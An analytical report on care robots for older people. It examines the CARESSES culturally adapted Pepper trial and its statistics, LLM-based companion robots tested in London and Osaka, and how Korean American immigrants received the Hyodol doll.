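The national targets are much more ambitious than the trials. Japan wants 10 million AI robots by 2040, but that goal covers the whole economy and does not specify how many would work in care. For care, the health ministry aims to make working time 20% more efficient by 2040. It also wants half of all care providers to use care technology in 2026 and 90% by 2029. About 75% of residential services already did so by September 2025, but they mostly used software and sensors, so providers could meet the targets without using any humanoid robots.

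Sensor makers have an easier route into homes that already use their products. At the October fair, Paramount Bed, which makes the Nemuri Scan mattress sensor, showed a device that detects when a nappy needs changing and another that records visits to the toilet. Both connect to its sleep-monitoring system, so staff can check their readings along with the sleep data.

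## A robot programmed to know its user's culture: the CARESSES trial

Sakura's manager had no way to teach Pepper the songs his residents liked. CARESSES, a project funded by the European Commission and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gave Pepper software about its users' cultures. The project then ran a randomised trial that, unlike the studies of Hyodol, compared a more culturally adapted version of the robot with a less adapted one.

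Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017), in *The CARESSES EU-Japan project*, took the term "cultural competence" from nursing, where it means giving effective care that takes account of people's beliefs, behaviour and needs. They argued that designers of care robots had worked on what a robot should do for someone and neglected how it should do it, such as whether to touch the person or which rooms to stay out of. They also expected cultural customisation to help companies sell robots in more countries. The project's partners included universities in Italy, Sweden, Britain and Japan, the British care-home company Advinia, and the European arm of SoftBank, Pepper's maker.

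### Where the cultural knowledge came from

Specialists in transcultural nursing, which studies how culture affects care, wrote the first material as imagined conversations between a robot and an older person. In one, Mrs Yamada, a 75-year-old who performed the tea ceremony in Kobe for 40 years, talks to a robot called Yuko. Yuko avoids direct questions. It mentions that she could video call her family and watches her face for a reaction.

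The nursing specialists then turned the conversations into guidelines, which they revised using input from roboticists and outside experts, and observations in care homes. *Encoding Guidelines for a Culturally Competent Robot for Elderly Care* (Sgorbissa, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2018) gives examples for the project's three groups, English, Indian and Japanese. In mid-afternoon, the robot should suggest singing if the user is Japanese, and in autumn it might propose the song "Red Dragonfly". It should nod up and down for an English user and from side to side for an Indian one.

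Some of the guidelines are better founded than others. The one about singing came from observation, but the one for an English woman in the afternoon, which has the robot ask about bridge, choirs, book clubs and women's clubs, came only from the imagined conversations.

Those conversations relied partly on Geert Hofstede's country scores, which rate national cultures from 0 to 100 on six scales, such as individualism. When Mrs Yamada asks for a manual before trying a video call, the specialists who wrote the conversations explain in a note that Japan scores high on avoiding uncertainty. When Mrs Smith, an English diabetic, says it is time for her tablets, they cite Britain's "pragmatic orientation". But people with diabetes presumably take their tablets on time in many countries, and many 75-year-olds would like a manual, whatever their culture. Because the same specialists wrote both the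 characters' lines and the explanations, the conversations could not have contradicted the theory.

### From guidelines to numbers

The software holds these ideas in a cultural knowledge base, a set of guesses about what people from a given culture are likely to value. *Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots* (Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues, 2019) describes its three layers. The first lists everything the robot can do or talk about, whatever the user's culture. The second gives each item a likelihood for each culture, and the third records what the robot has learned about one person.

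Each likelihood takes one of five values: very low (0.05), low (0.1), medium (0.2), high (0.4) or very high (0.7). The team used a coarse scale because precise statistics on, say, how many British people eat biscuits for breakfast are hard to find, but experts can make rough estimates from books and websites. Even a "high" likelihood of 0.4 is an estimate that most people in the group would say no.

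When Pepper has no information about a person except their culture, it uses the greeting most likely for that culture. It waves to a British user and greets an Indian one with a *namaste*, palms pressed together. In conversation, it asks about the most likely item it has not yet covered, but it asks general questions before specific ones. For example, it asks whether Mrs Smith eats breakfast before asking whether she has tea with it.

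Experts wrote the robot's sentences, some as templates that the software fills in, so that "Do you like…?" can become a question about coffee or espresso. *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* (Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021) reports that a later version had 2,470 topics and 24,033 sentences. The robot picked up keywords in the user's speech and switched to the matching topic. If it found no match, it continued with the current topic or moved to a related one.

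### How one answer changes the other guesses

The robot also uses each answer to revise its guesses about things it has not asked about. Sgorbissa and colleagues demonstrated this with an invented Indian user called Kabir. Pepper greeted him with a *namaste* and started talking about traditional Indian dress. After Kabir brought up wearing a kimono, it later asked him about Japanese breakfasts, partly because of his answers about hobbies.

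The robot calculates such a jump with Bayes' rule, which updates a probability using new evidence. Suppose the robot starts 80% sure that Kabir's habits are Indian, with 10% each for English and Japanese. Bruno and colleagues used this 80-10-10 split in their test, with other nationalities. Suppose the likelihood of enjoying wearing a kimono is 0.4 for a Japanese user and 0.05 for an Indian or English one. These likelihoods, and those in the table below, are illustrative values from the project's scale.

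Kabir says he enjoys wearing a kimono. The robot multiplies each starting probability by the likelihood of that answer:

- Indian: 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.040
- English: 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005
- Japanese: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.040

The three add up to 0.085. Dividing each by that total gives 47% for Indian, 6% for English and 47% for Japanese. The robot then recalculates every other guess as an average of the three cultures' likelihoods, weighted by these percentages. For miso soup at breakfast, the result is 0.47 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.05 + 0.47 × 0.7, or about 36%.

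| Guess about Kabir | Likelihood if Indian, English, Japanese | At the start | After he says yes to the kimono | After he also says no to miso soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches Bollywood films | 0.7, 0.05, 0.05 | 57% | 36% | 50% |
| Has miso soup for breakfast | 0.05, 0.05, 0.7 | 12% | 36% | 0% |
| Plays bridge | 0.1, 0.4, 0.05 | 13% | 9% | 12% |

One remark about clothes has made the robot as likely to ask about miso soup as about Bollywood. The robot is also less likely to ask about bridge, although Kabir has said nothing about cards. When he says he does not have miso soup, the probability that his habits are Japanese drops to 22%, and the robot is again more likely to ask about Bollywood. It still stores his liking for kimonos as a fact about him.

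The full software has further links. If someone says they never eat breakfast, one version drops every question about breakfast foods. That saves time but loses information, because people who say this may still have a coffee and a biscuit.

### How the design tries to avoid stereotyping

The team knew that a robot programmed with facts about Japanese people could easily stereotype them, and several design features are meant to prevent this. The user says which culture they belong to. The first layer includes things from every culture, so an Indian user who dislikes Bollywood can still talk about Clint Eastwood. No group habit has a likelihood above 0.7, so the robot never treats one as certain. It generally phrases its guesses as questions, and a user's own answer always overrides the likelihood for their group.

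The robot's questions probably do more good than its guesses. In another script, a robot asks Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot who has lived in Britain since she was 20, whether she would like it to call her Kyria Maria, a respectful form of address. She says yes. A real woman with that history might well prefer "Maria" or "Mrs Christou", and the robot would find out only by asking.

But a question can itself express a stereotype. In a sample conversation from Grassi and colleagues, the robot says to Mrs Smith, "I know that many English persons love tea. Do you?" She might find this charming, or feel that the robot is responding to her nationality rather than to her. The Kabir example has a deeper problem, because the robot connects kimonos to soup only through nationality. If Kabir liked kimonos because he had worked in textiles, a person would ask him about fabrics, but the robot's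 culture percentages lead it to ask about his breakfast. The software assumes that anyone with one Japanese taste is likely to have others, although it avoids assuming that all Indians are alike. One more answer can correct the mistake, which is an advantage over a fixed script.

### A test of the guesses on Italians and Germans

Bruno and colleagues tested how quickly the software learns about a person. They put 122 questions online about breakfast, sport, holidays and manners, and 124 Italians and 35 Germans answered them. They then replayed the answers to count how many questions each method would have needed to find the things a person said yes to.

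For the Italians, the best methods found half of a person's yes answers with less than half as many questions as a random order needed. Cultural knowledge helped most on subjects that differ by country, such as public holidays, and less on sport. A random order is a weak baseline, though, because it is as likely to start with a question about the Japanese emperor's birthday as with one about shaking hands.

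The team also tried starting the software with the wrong nationality. Even when it started with Japanese guesses for Italians and Germans, it did better than the random order, so some of the improvement came from learning as it went along rather than from knowing their nationality. For Germans who lived in Italy, starting with Italian guesses generally worked better than starting with German ones. No Japanese people took part, so the Japanese guesses were only used as a wrong starting point.

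### The trial in nine care homes

The trial took place in 2019 in eight care homes in England and one assisted living facility in Japan. *The CARESSES study protocol* (Papadopoulos, Hill and colleagues, 2020) set a target of 45 residents, 15 from each of the three cultures. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) reports that 33 residents completed the trial. Fifteen identified as English, 15 as Indian and 3 as Japanese, and their average age was 82. Staff screened out people with more than mild cognitive impairment, so the participants were quite unlike the residents of Sakura.

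Of 99 eligible residents, 45 agreed to take part, and ten of those dropped out before the sessions began. The most common reason for refusing was tiredness (14 people). Only three said they were against robots in care homes.

Researchers randomly assigned 12 residents to the adapted Pepper, 11 to a less adapted Pepper and 10 to their usual care. Those with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks, in their own bedrooms. They could talk to it, play games, listen to music, watch videos or call relatives. No one operated Pepper remotely, but researchers watched by camera from nearby and stepped in when something broke down. The robot stayed in one spot and turned to face the person.

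The adapted Pepper had information about the person's culture from the start. With an English resident it would wave and bring up football or the Second World War. In the second week it began learning personal preferences and used each answer to revise related guesses, as in Kabir's case. The less adapted Pepper lacked this cultural information, so it might bow to an English resident and ask about sumo. It also stored personal answers in the second week but did not use them to revise its other guesses.

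Residents did not know which robot they had, and neither did the care staff.

| Average score | Adapted Pepper (12 people) | Less adapted Pepper (11) | Usual care (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing (0 to 100) | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| Overall mental health (0 to 100) | 77.6 → 78.4 | 73.5 → 68.0 | 76.2 → 63.3 |
| Freedom from limits due to emotional problems (0 to 100) | 86.1 → 90.3 | 87.9 → 60.6 | 73.3 → 53.3 |
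| Loneliness (8 to 32, higher is lonelier) | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |
| Robot's cultural competence, after one and two weeks (0 to 28) | 20.8 → 22.4 | 19.5 → 21.3 | not asked |

The main result was that emotional wellbeing improved more with the adapted robot than under usual care (*p* = .019). Loneliness and physical health did not change significantly.

The two groups' changes differed by 21.5 points, and about 15 of those points came from the decline under usual care. That is a strangely large drop in wellbeing for two weeks in which the residents' care did not change. The spread of scores in that group also more than doubled, which suggests that a few of the ten residents became much unhappier while the others changed little. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some may have been disappointed to see others get a robot. If so, part of the robot's apparent benefit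 came from the trial making the comparison group unhappier. The robot groups also saw much more of the researchers.

The result could also be due to chance. The team compared these two groups on 12 scores. If the robot had no effect and the scores were independent, there would be about a one in five chance of at least one *p*-value of .019 or lower. The scores overlap, so the real chance is somewhat lower.

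### The adapted robot against the less adapted one

Only the comparison between the two versions of Pepper tests cultural adaptation. It is also fairer, because everyone in it had a robot and nobody knew which version.

Emotional wellbeing rose by 6.3 points with the adapted robot and 0.7 with the other. Papadopoulos and colleagues do not report a significance test for this difference. The trial had groups of 12 and 11 people, but it would have needed roughly 145 in each to reliably detect a true difference of 5.6 points, or fewer if the analysis allowed for people's starting scores.

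The largest gap between the robots was in how far emotional problems limited people's usual activities. Scores rose slightly with the adapted Pepper and fell by 27 points with the other. The scale has three yes-or-no questions, so in a group of 11 the drop amounts to nine changed answers out of 33. The difference between the robots was not significant (*p* = .066).

The published figures for overall mental health conflict. The text gives *p* = .065 for the adapted robot against the less adapted one, but a table gives the same figure for the adapted robot against usual care. The table's effect size fits a comparison of 22 people, the combined size of the adapted-robot and usual-care groups, rather than the 23 people who had robots. Two results were probably swapped in the text. If so, the figure for the two robots is .054. Both figures are above the usual significance threshold of .05.

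Residents rated the adapted Pepper 22.4 out of 28 for cultural competence and the less adapted one 21.3, a small gap given that this was what the designers had changed. With groups this small, the true difference could be anything from about two points in favour of the less adapted robot to four in favour of the adapted one. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that ratings improved more for the adapted robot in the second week, but the totals they report rose by 1.6 points for the adapted robot and 1.8 for the other.

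One explanation is that the less adapted Pepper was already good enough. It remembered what people told it, and a resident who has told the robot that she dislikes football may not care whether its first guess was based on information about English culture. Another is that six sessions were too few, especially as the adapted robot did not use all its software until the second week. The trial's results are consistent with both explanations.

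The less adapted robot may also have made adaptation look more useful than it is. Asking an Englishwoman about sumo is an odd guess at her interests, and an ordinary robot wouldn't make one. A plain Pepper that opened by asking "What do you like doing?" would have been a tougher comparison.

### What three Japanese residents can show

The trial provides almost no evidence about older people in Japan because it had only three Japanese participants, all women living in one facility, with an average age of 86. Papadopoulos and colleagues do not report the women's results separately and left their answers out of the loneliness comparison.

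The protocol allowed 12 weeks and three robots for the Japanese part of the trial. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that time, costs and the small number of suitable residents in each home kept the whole trial small, but they do not explain why recruitment fell so far short in Japan.

The English and Indian groups were the right size, but the Indian participants lived in British care homes and had to be able to talk to the robot in English. Pepper could greet them with a *namaste* and discuss Indian films, but it could not speak Hindi or Gujarati. For some of them, being spoken to in one of those languages might have mattered more than anything Pepper did.

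A cultural knowledge base seems most useful for someone from a minority, living in a home where the staff may know little about her religion, food or films. In most Japanese care homes, the residents and nearly all the staff are Japanese, as is the company that sells Pepper, so telling the robot that its user is Japanese adds little. Sakura's manager wanted local songs, and a user's nationality isn't enough to choose those. "Red Dragonfly" is known all over Japan, so a home would still need a way to add songs from its own area.

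### Robots that use language models

A language model can now produce much of what the CARESSES team had to write by hand. In 2021, Grassi and colleagues explained that they had not used one because models that learn from online conversations can pick up offensive or biased language, a serious risk with frail users, and because what counts as offensive differs between cultures. Language models have since become much better at conversation, and the Genoa researchers moved towards them in *Enhancing LLM-Based Human-Robot Interaction with Nuances for Diversity Awareness* (2024).

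The change solves some of the problems of 2019. A robot that understands whole sentences can follow Kabir when the conversation moves from kimonos to textiles. Nobody has to write 24,000 sentences, and a care home's manager could tell the robot in plain Japanese which songs his residents like. But a nurse can no longer check the robot's assumptions. In the CARESSES knowledge base, anyone who disagreed that 70% of a group liked something could find the number and change it. A language model has no such list, so its assumptions about older Japanese women may show only in what it says.

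Some researchers have begun to look for those assumptions. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) checks social robots that run on language models against the moral norms of particular cultures. Others test whether a model can adapt to a culture. In *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction* (2025), people from different cultural backgrounds judged ways of conveying emotion by touch that a language model had devised. The model could adapt touch to a culture when the researchers guided it properly, but they also warn of mismatches between cultures. Participants found touch more acceptable when a person was expressing emotion to a robot than when the robot started it. This suggests that people are more likely to accept Hyodol's requests for a pat on the head than the hugs in some of the CARESSES scripts.

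*S.E.A.G.R* (2026) describes a greeting robot that adjusts to a person's culture and emotions, and it cites CARESSES as an example of a system that adapts speech and gestures for older people. It also cites earlier research in which greetings suited to a person's culture made a robot more acceptable and caused less discomfort. This evidence concerns the first moments of an encounter, when the robot knows nothing else about the person and a guess based on nationality is most useful.

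Newer research on what follows the greeting is closer to the second week of the CARESSES trial than to the first. *Don't Box Me In* (2026) proposes that a model should adjust its view of a person's culture during a conversation instead of relying on a fixed label. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) looks at adaptation over a series of encounters. Neither involves robots. Researchers can test a language model on written conversations much faster than they can test a robot in a care home, but such tests can only measure whether the model's behaviour fits the norm the researchers chose, which an 86-year-old may not share.

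Asking the user remains the simplest safeguard against wrong assumptions. *LLM-enhanced Interactions in Human-Robot Collaborative Drawing with Older Adults* (2025) cites research by Spitale and colleagues on a robot wellbeing coach that used a language model. They advise that such a robot should ask follow-up questions and not assume anything about a person that the person has not confirmed. CARESSES had the same principle, but its robot could only ask questions written in advance.

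Enthusiasm for cultural adaptation has grown faster than the trial evidence for it. *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* reviews work on robots in African health care, on dementia care in India and on users in Pakistan, where acceptance depended on Urdu, sensitivity to religion and familiar ways of interacting. It concludes that future robots should be "culturally adaptive rather than culturally neutral". Any talking robot has to speak a language its user understands, so the Urdu finding does not show that deeper adaptation is worthwhile. The best available test of deeper adaptation is still the CARESSES trial, which compared a group of 12 people with a group of 11.

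A better test would now be much easier to prepare. Researchers could give the same language-model robot to three groups of older people in Japan. They would give it no information about the first group, only the nationality and age of people in the second, and a page of notes from a relative or caregiver about the life of each person in the third. If the second group did no better than the first, the cultural file would be unnecessary. If the third did best, the useful knowledge would be about the person's own life, like what Maria knew about Mr Rey's dog.

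## Conversational robots shaped with older people in Osaka and London

Researchers in Japan and Britain have also tried co-design as a way to find out what users want from a companion robot that runs on a language model.

### What 17 people in London and eight in Osaka said

For *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, Satake, Nygren and colleagues (2026) consulted two groups. In London, 17 older people living in the community tried the robot in focus groups. In Osaka, eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment (memory or thinking problems less severe than dementia) used it at home for a week and then gave interviews. The team also collected questionnaires and logs of the home conversations.

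Participants thought the robot could support lonely older people, though that does not mean they wanted one themselves. Many of their complaints were about problems in conversation, such as slow replies and trouble taking turns to speak. The robot gave them some sense of company, but its conversation lacked depth and did not always suit them. They wanted to control the robot themselves. They also worried about what would happen to their data, who would have access to such robots, and whether the robots would replace human contact.

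The study provides little evidence about how the two groups differed. The researchers built their themes from the London discussions, the larger set, and then fitted the Osaka comments into them, so a worry that only the Japanese participants had could easily have been lost. Even a clear difference would have had several possible causes besides culture, because the Osaka group had cognitive impairment and had lived with the robot, while the London group had met it in a session with other people. Someone who has just lived with a robot for a week, for example, is more likely to complain that it is hard to control at home.

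The complaints both groups shared still matter for cultural adaptation. Waiting for every answer will probably leave people dissatisfied in any language, so designers may do better to shorten the delays before working on festivals and greetings.

### What the next version changed

*Focus group-led refinement of an LLM-enabled companion robot for older people* (2026) describes two rounds of tests with Sota, a tabletop robot from the Japanese company Vstone that was run with the language model GPT-4o. Eighteen older people took part in the first round, and the researchers compared the answers of the 17 eligible people who returned for the second. Between rounds, they changed the speech software so that it transcribed people while they were still talking, and simplified the signals showing whose turn it was to speak.

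The median wait for a reply fell from 9.8 seconds to 4.7. In the first round the software missed 37% of the words people said, so the language model often replied to sentences with large gaps. In the second round it missed 7%. Scores on the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 100, rose from 56.2 to 66.9. Some of that rise could be because people were more familiar with the robot the second time, but familiarity is unlikely to explain much of the change in waiting time or missed words.

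Participants found the second version smoother, and its replies fitted the conversation better. But it still interrupted them, they still found its conversation superficial, and they felt only a modest sense of companionship. Its ratings for qualities such as likeability hardly changed.

The researchers conclude that fluency is not enough, and that a companion robot also needs shared memories, a character suited to the user's age, and the right amount of give and take. The claim about fluency goes a little too far, because the robot was still far from fluent. It took 4.7 seconds to reply, whereas people in conversation usually answer each other in well under a second. Newer voice systems can reply much faster, but researchers would need to test one with the same people to tell how much of the shallowness was due to the delay.

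Shared memories would also make the privacy problem worse, because a robot can only ask about someone's sister next week if it has stored what that person said about her this week. The London and Osaka participants were concerned about both shallow conversation and data, so each user would probably need to decide what the robot remembers.

Other teams have also made a robot easier to use by repeatedly testing and changing it. Patients and their families tried a robot in a French hospital in three waves, according to *Acceptability and usability of a socially assistive robot* (2025). The robot's usability score rose from 47.9 to 57.4 and then to 69.3, and the most important change was adding a language model.

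### Sixteen weeks with a scripted robot

Some of the Osaka researchers had already learned the limits of scripted conversation in a longer trial, described in *A Conversational Robot for Cognitively Impaired Older People Who Live Alone* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 11 patients from two memory clinics in 2021 and lent them RoBoHoN, a humanoid robot about 20 cm tall made by the Japanese company Sharp, for 16 weeks. The researchers had customised it to make it quicker and simpler to use. It could sing, gesture and answer simple remarks such as "Good morning", but it could not follow complicated speech.

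This single-arm study tested a finished product, so it was not co-design, though the complaints it collected were useful to designers. Two women dropped out after three months. One, aged 81, was frustrated that the robot kept interrupting her video calls with her family. The other, aged 88, said she had no time to play with it. The nine people who finished had an average age of 82. Six had mild dementia due to Alzheimer's disease, two had mild cognitive impairment, and one had late-onset psychosis with a similar level of impairment.

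The nine gave RoBoHoN an average usability score of 81.7, well above the 66.9 for the improved Sota, although Sota could hold an open conversation. RoBoHoN may have scored higher because its users had 16 weeks to get used to it and because the score leaves out the two who gave up. The patients may also have scored it higher out of politeness, because Satake and Nagata explained the study to them, visited them at home, asked the questions and took notes, and Satake was several participants' doctor.

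The median loneliness score fell from 37 to 35 on the scale of 20 to 80, and the median depression score (GDS-S) fell from 5 to 3. Neither change was statistically significant, nor was any change on the other seven scales. The participants had little room to improve. Their average loneliness at the start was 38.6, lower than is usual for older Japanese people and well below the 44.0 of the rural Hyodol users, and none had clinically significant depressive symptoms. Nagata and colleagues estimate that a trial with a comparison group would need about 98 people per group to detect an effect of this size on loneliness, and 38 for depression, before allowing for dropouts.

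The loneliness questionnaire may also have failed to capture how lonely one participant, an 89-year-old woman, was. She told the interviewers, "This robot is the only thing I can talk to now." She had the smallest social network of the nine but the lowest loneliness score at the start. She may have become lonelier during the trial, which took place in the pandemic, or she may not have wanted to admit loneliness on a form.

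The interviews produced more specific complaints than the questionnaires. Six people mentioned slow or missing replies. One caregiver said the robot responded badly when the television was on, and another was annoyed that it reacted while their mother was on the phone. The robot's eyes changed colour to show when it was listening, and one user found it hard to time her speech to the colours. Some liked it anyway, including the woman with psychosis, who said she was happy just to have talked to it, even when it did not reply.

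Five people asked for reminders. One wanted a warning if she went out with the gas on, which older Koreans also wanted in the AgeTech survey. Others suggested a way to check that the person was safe, and news chosen to suit their interests.

Longer use did not make the conversation more satisfying. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2026) followed five women aged 85 to 90 who kept RoBoHoN for 18 months. They found it easy to operate but were disappointed by its conversation. In their earlier report on the 16-week trial, the researchers suggested adding a language model but warned that it might contradict a user's memories or delusions and distress her.

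### LOVOT and a trial that varies its behaviour

LOVOT, a Japanese robot, avoids the problem of poor conversation by not talking. It is soft and warm, moves on small wheels and makes sounds like a baby animal. In a pilot that Zhang and Qin summarise, 15 single older people in Singapore met it repeatedly. They became less lonely and happier, their quality of life improved, and they came to see the robot as more sociable. The pilot had no comparison group, so the improvement could be due to the attention participants received. Because it took place in Singapore, it is also not evidence about how older Japanese people respond to LOVOT.

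A trial registered as *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)* (2025) should be more informative. It compares three groups in long-term care. One has a LOVOT that moves around and seeks attention, one has the same robot sitting still and responding only to touch, and one has no robot. If the first two groups improve equally, LOVOT's pursuit of people adds nothing to having something soft and warm to hold. Research on Hyodol's grandchild character lacks this kind of comparison.

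### How designers in France and Japan pictured older users

Designers who choose a robot's functions without older people present have to imagine them. Tamaki-Welply studied the users whom designers had imagined for LOVOT and two French robots, Kompai and the small humanoid Nao. The research included interviews with ten people who helped design or develop the robots, and 69 hours of observation in care facilities in 2022 and 2023.

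Kompai and Nao rested on what Tamaki-Welply calls a "boundary-based" picture, in which the older person lacks an ability, a professional helps to make up for it, and the robot is the professional's tool. LOVOT rested on a "relational" picture, in which everyone, including the robot, needs others. An older person can therefore look after LOVOT as well as take comfort from it, much as Hyodol's owners comfort it like a needy grandchild.

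The French robots often fitted badly with what residents were doing. In one session, Nao gave instructions for stepping around plastic sticks and rings on the floor. One resident, Yves, had watched the others and seemed to remember the order, but when he moved before Nao's instruction, the therapist told him to wait and listen. The therapist later explained that the point was to hold back and follow directions, not to rely on memory. In a quiz, Nao sometimes failed to praise correct answers when several people spoke at once.

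Kompai's makers had imagined one person using the robot to practise walking. At the end of a year's trial, one home was instead using the tablet on the robot's front for colouring. The session was meant for a group, but one woman coloured while the others lost interest and went back to their sofas.

Residents responded differently to LOVOT in the Japanese facility. A woman in a wheelchair straightened her back to reach it, and another resident stopped on her way to rehabilitation to hold it. It also bumped into people's feet and distracted them from their exercises, so a therapist used a setting that kept it still.

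Tamaki-Welply notes that the picture of users built into LOVOT departs from the Euro-American ideal of the independent individual, but this doesn't show that Japanese designers in general think differently from French ones. The study covered one Japanese robot and two French ones, each built for a different purpose, and LOVOT accounted for 48 of the 69 hours. The Japanese engineers whom Wright observed had a thoroughly boundary-based picture of users, dividing care into tasks and looking for a machine to do each. Tamaki-Welply also finds that all three robots are designed for an older person who lacks something, either ability or company.

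Consulting professionals did not prevent the trouble with Nao. A care home had helped develop its exercises, which copied what the home's therapist and psychologist already did. The exercises suited a therapist's idea of a good session, but a resident who was ahead of the robot had to wait for it.

### Test sites in Japan and South Korea

Both countries have test sites like the living lab in Seongnam that Hyodol's maker used. Japan's health ministry has supported a network of living labs for care technology since 2020, and South Korea's National Rehabilitation Center in Seoul has a model home for testing care robots. At these sites, caregivers can try a machine without putting a frail resident at risk and tell the maker what is wrong with it while changes are still fairly cheap.

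LOVOT's makers had aimed the robot at a wide public, and a Japanese living lab separate from the company helped to make it more suitable for older adults. The lab's innovation manager told Tamaki-Welply that she saw LOVOT as a pet that could connect people, and mentioned a family whose grandchildren came to visit after the grandparents got one. This is the lab's own account of its influence, and it includes no measure of whether older people preferred the adapted robot.

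Little published research covers living labs for people with dementia. The studies in the review *Using Living Labs to Explore Needs and Solutions for Older Adults* came from only four labs. One of them, in Paris, can rearrange its rooms to resemble a home. RoBoHoN interrupted its users' family calls and reacted to noise during ordinary days, and even a realistic room may not reveal such problems. A lab is better suited to testing whether a caregiver can steer a lifting machine through a doorway.

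### Who takes part, and when

Usually only a few willing people help to shape a robot. Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably favoured people who were comfortable with technology. Some participants also know very little about the robot they are discussing. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* reports on workshops in Sweden with 28 older people who watched a two-minute demonstration but did not talk to the robot. They could say what they hoped for or feared, but could not have discovered that slow replies make a robot tiring to talk to.

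Many studies also leave out people with dementia. For example, *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared a robot with a human partner in a study in Germany. The study accepted only people with normal scores on a memory and thinking test and excluded anyone with diagnosed dementia or severe mental illness. The same rules would have excluded seven of the nine people who finished the Osaka home trial. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) is a review that also covers only older people without cognitive impairment.

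Researchers have these rules because people with dementia may not be able to give informed consent or answer a questionnaire reliably. But cities such as Cheongju now lend talking dolls specifically to people with dementia, and evidence from healthy volunteers doesn't cover these users.

Designers need to do more than ask people with dementia for suggestions. In the Osaka home trial, six of the nine patients proposed no new function and five named no weakness, while their caregivers gave many of the specific complaints. A caregiver's complaint may reflect the caregiver's own annoyance, so designers would also need to watch what the person with dementia does with the robot, as Tamaki-Welply did with Yves. Therapists may not be able to speak for patients either. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes MindTalker, a conversational program built on the language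 model GPT-4 and designed with clinical therapists. Eight people with early dementia who used it for about a month enjoyed the novelty but wanted more consistent and meaningful conversation.

The researchers had already chosen a talking companion as the response to loneliness before the older people in London and Osaka met their robot, which limited what participants' objections could change. Their complaints about delay could lead to faster software, but a software update could not resolve their worry that robots would replace people. To act on that worry, a team would have to consult older people before choosing a robot, and be prepared to spend the money on something else, such as more visits.

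## Robots given to people they were not designed for

Sometimes an organisation gives a finished robot to people its designers did not have in mind. Korean immigrants in the United States, disabled people and middle-aged men have lived with Hyodol, a talking doll designed as a grandchild for older Koreans who live alone. Care staff in Denmark and Finland have tried Silbot, a Korean robot that leads memory games.

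Such transfers can show how far a design depends on its original users, but rejection alone does not show a cultural mismatch. The new users may also be younger, busier or sicker than the intended ones, or the robot may work badly for everyone. One check is whether the intended users make the same complaint. If older people in South Korea also dislike the doll's sudden voice, emigration does not explain a Korean American's dislike of it. Another is whether the complaint disappears when someone changes only the robot's language, content or manner.

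### Hyodol among Korean immigrants in the United States

In *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, Lee, Yun and Park (2024) gave the doll to 41 Korean-speaking immigrants aged 65 or over in a metropolitan area of the northeastern United States. They recruited the participants through a community centre for low-income older Asian Americans, giving priority to people who lived alone and had no pet. The 35 who finished the study were about 81 years old on average and had lived in the United States for about 37 years.

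Participants received a Korean doll that was almost unchanged. It had more than 10,000 recorded lines in Korean, told folk tales, and read from the Bible or Buddhist scripture half an hour before its owner's bedtime. *Effects of Companion Robots on Depression and Social Isolation* (Lee, 2023), an early report on the project, described further cultural adaptation for American users as the next stage. The team spent 90 to 120 minutes in each home introducing the doll, left a wall poster explaining its functions with pictures, and kept two people available to fix problems.

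Six people returned the doll within a week. After four months, the researchers offered the other 35 the choice of keeping it for free or returning it, and 24 kept it. In all, 17 of the 41 people (41%) returned a free doll that spoke their first language, and many of them gave more than one reason.

| Reason for returning the doll | Within a week (6 people) | After four months (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
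| Its sound bothered them | 2 | 5 |
| It would suit someone else better | 2 | 4 |
| Too busy to interact with it | 4 | 1 |
| Disliked the recorded messages | 0 | 4 |
| Too ill or disabled to interact with it | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted content relevant to immigrants | 0 | 2 |
| Hard to maintain | 0 | 2 |
| "Not good for me" | 2 | 0 |
| Disliked its functions | 1 | 0 |
| It malfunctioned | 0 | 1 |

Only two people gave a reason that clearly points to a cultural mismatch. They wanted information for immigrants that fitted their lives in the United States, but the doll's content was written for Korean villages and cities and did not include this.

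The most common complaint was about the sound. People who lived alone found it unsettling when the doll suddenly spoke, and one woman switched it off because it talked over her television. The company's instructor warned welfare staff in Hongseong that users in South Korea have the same complaint.

One immigrant woman said she had adored the doll until she noticed that it kept repeating itself. Most of the Korean users whom Yoo and colleagues studied also soon tired of its songs and quizzes, so boredom with the recordings is not specific to immigrants. Some of the immigrants wanted more Korean content and asked for a wider choice of current Korean pop songs.

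Four of the six people who gave up within a week said they were too busy. Lee and colleagues conclude that these people led active lives, were neither isolated nor lonely, and were poor candidates for the doll. The doll's requests to be held and patted can be a nuisance to someone who is about to go out. Some users came to see it as a grandchild and felt guilty that they had no time to play with it. They responded to the doll's neediness as its designer intended, but the doll became a burden to them.

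Six people said the doll would suit someone else better, such as a housebound person or someone in the countryside. Lee and colleagues see this as generosity that may be typical of this group of immigrants. It may also have been a polite way to refuse a gift.

### Who kept the doll

People who returned the doll after four months had lived in the United States for an average of 38.7 years, compared with 35.0 for those who kept it. This fits the idea that distance from life in Korea made people return the doll, but with groups of 11 and 24 people, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

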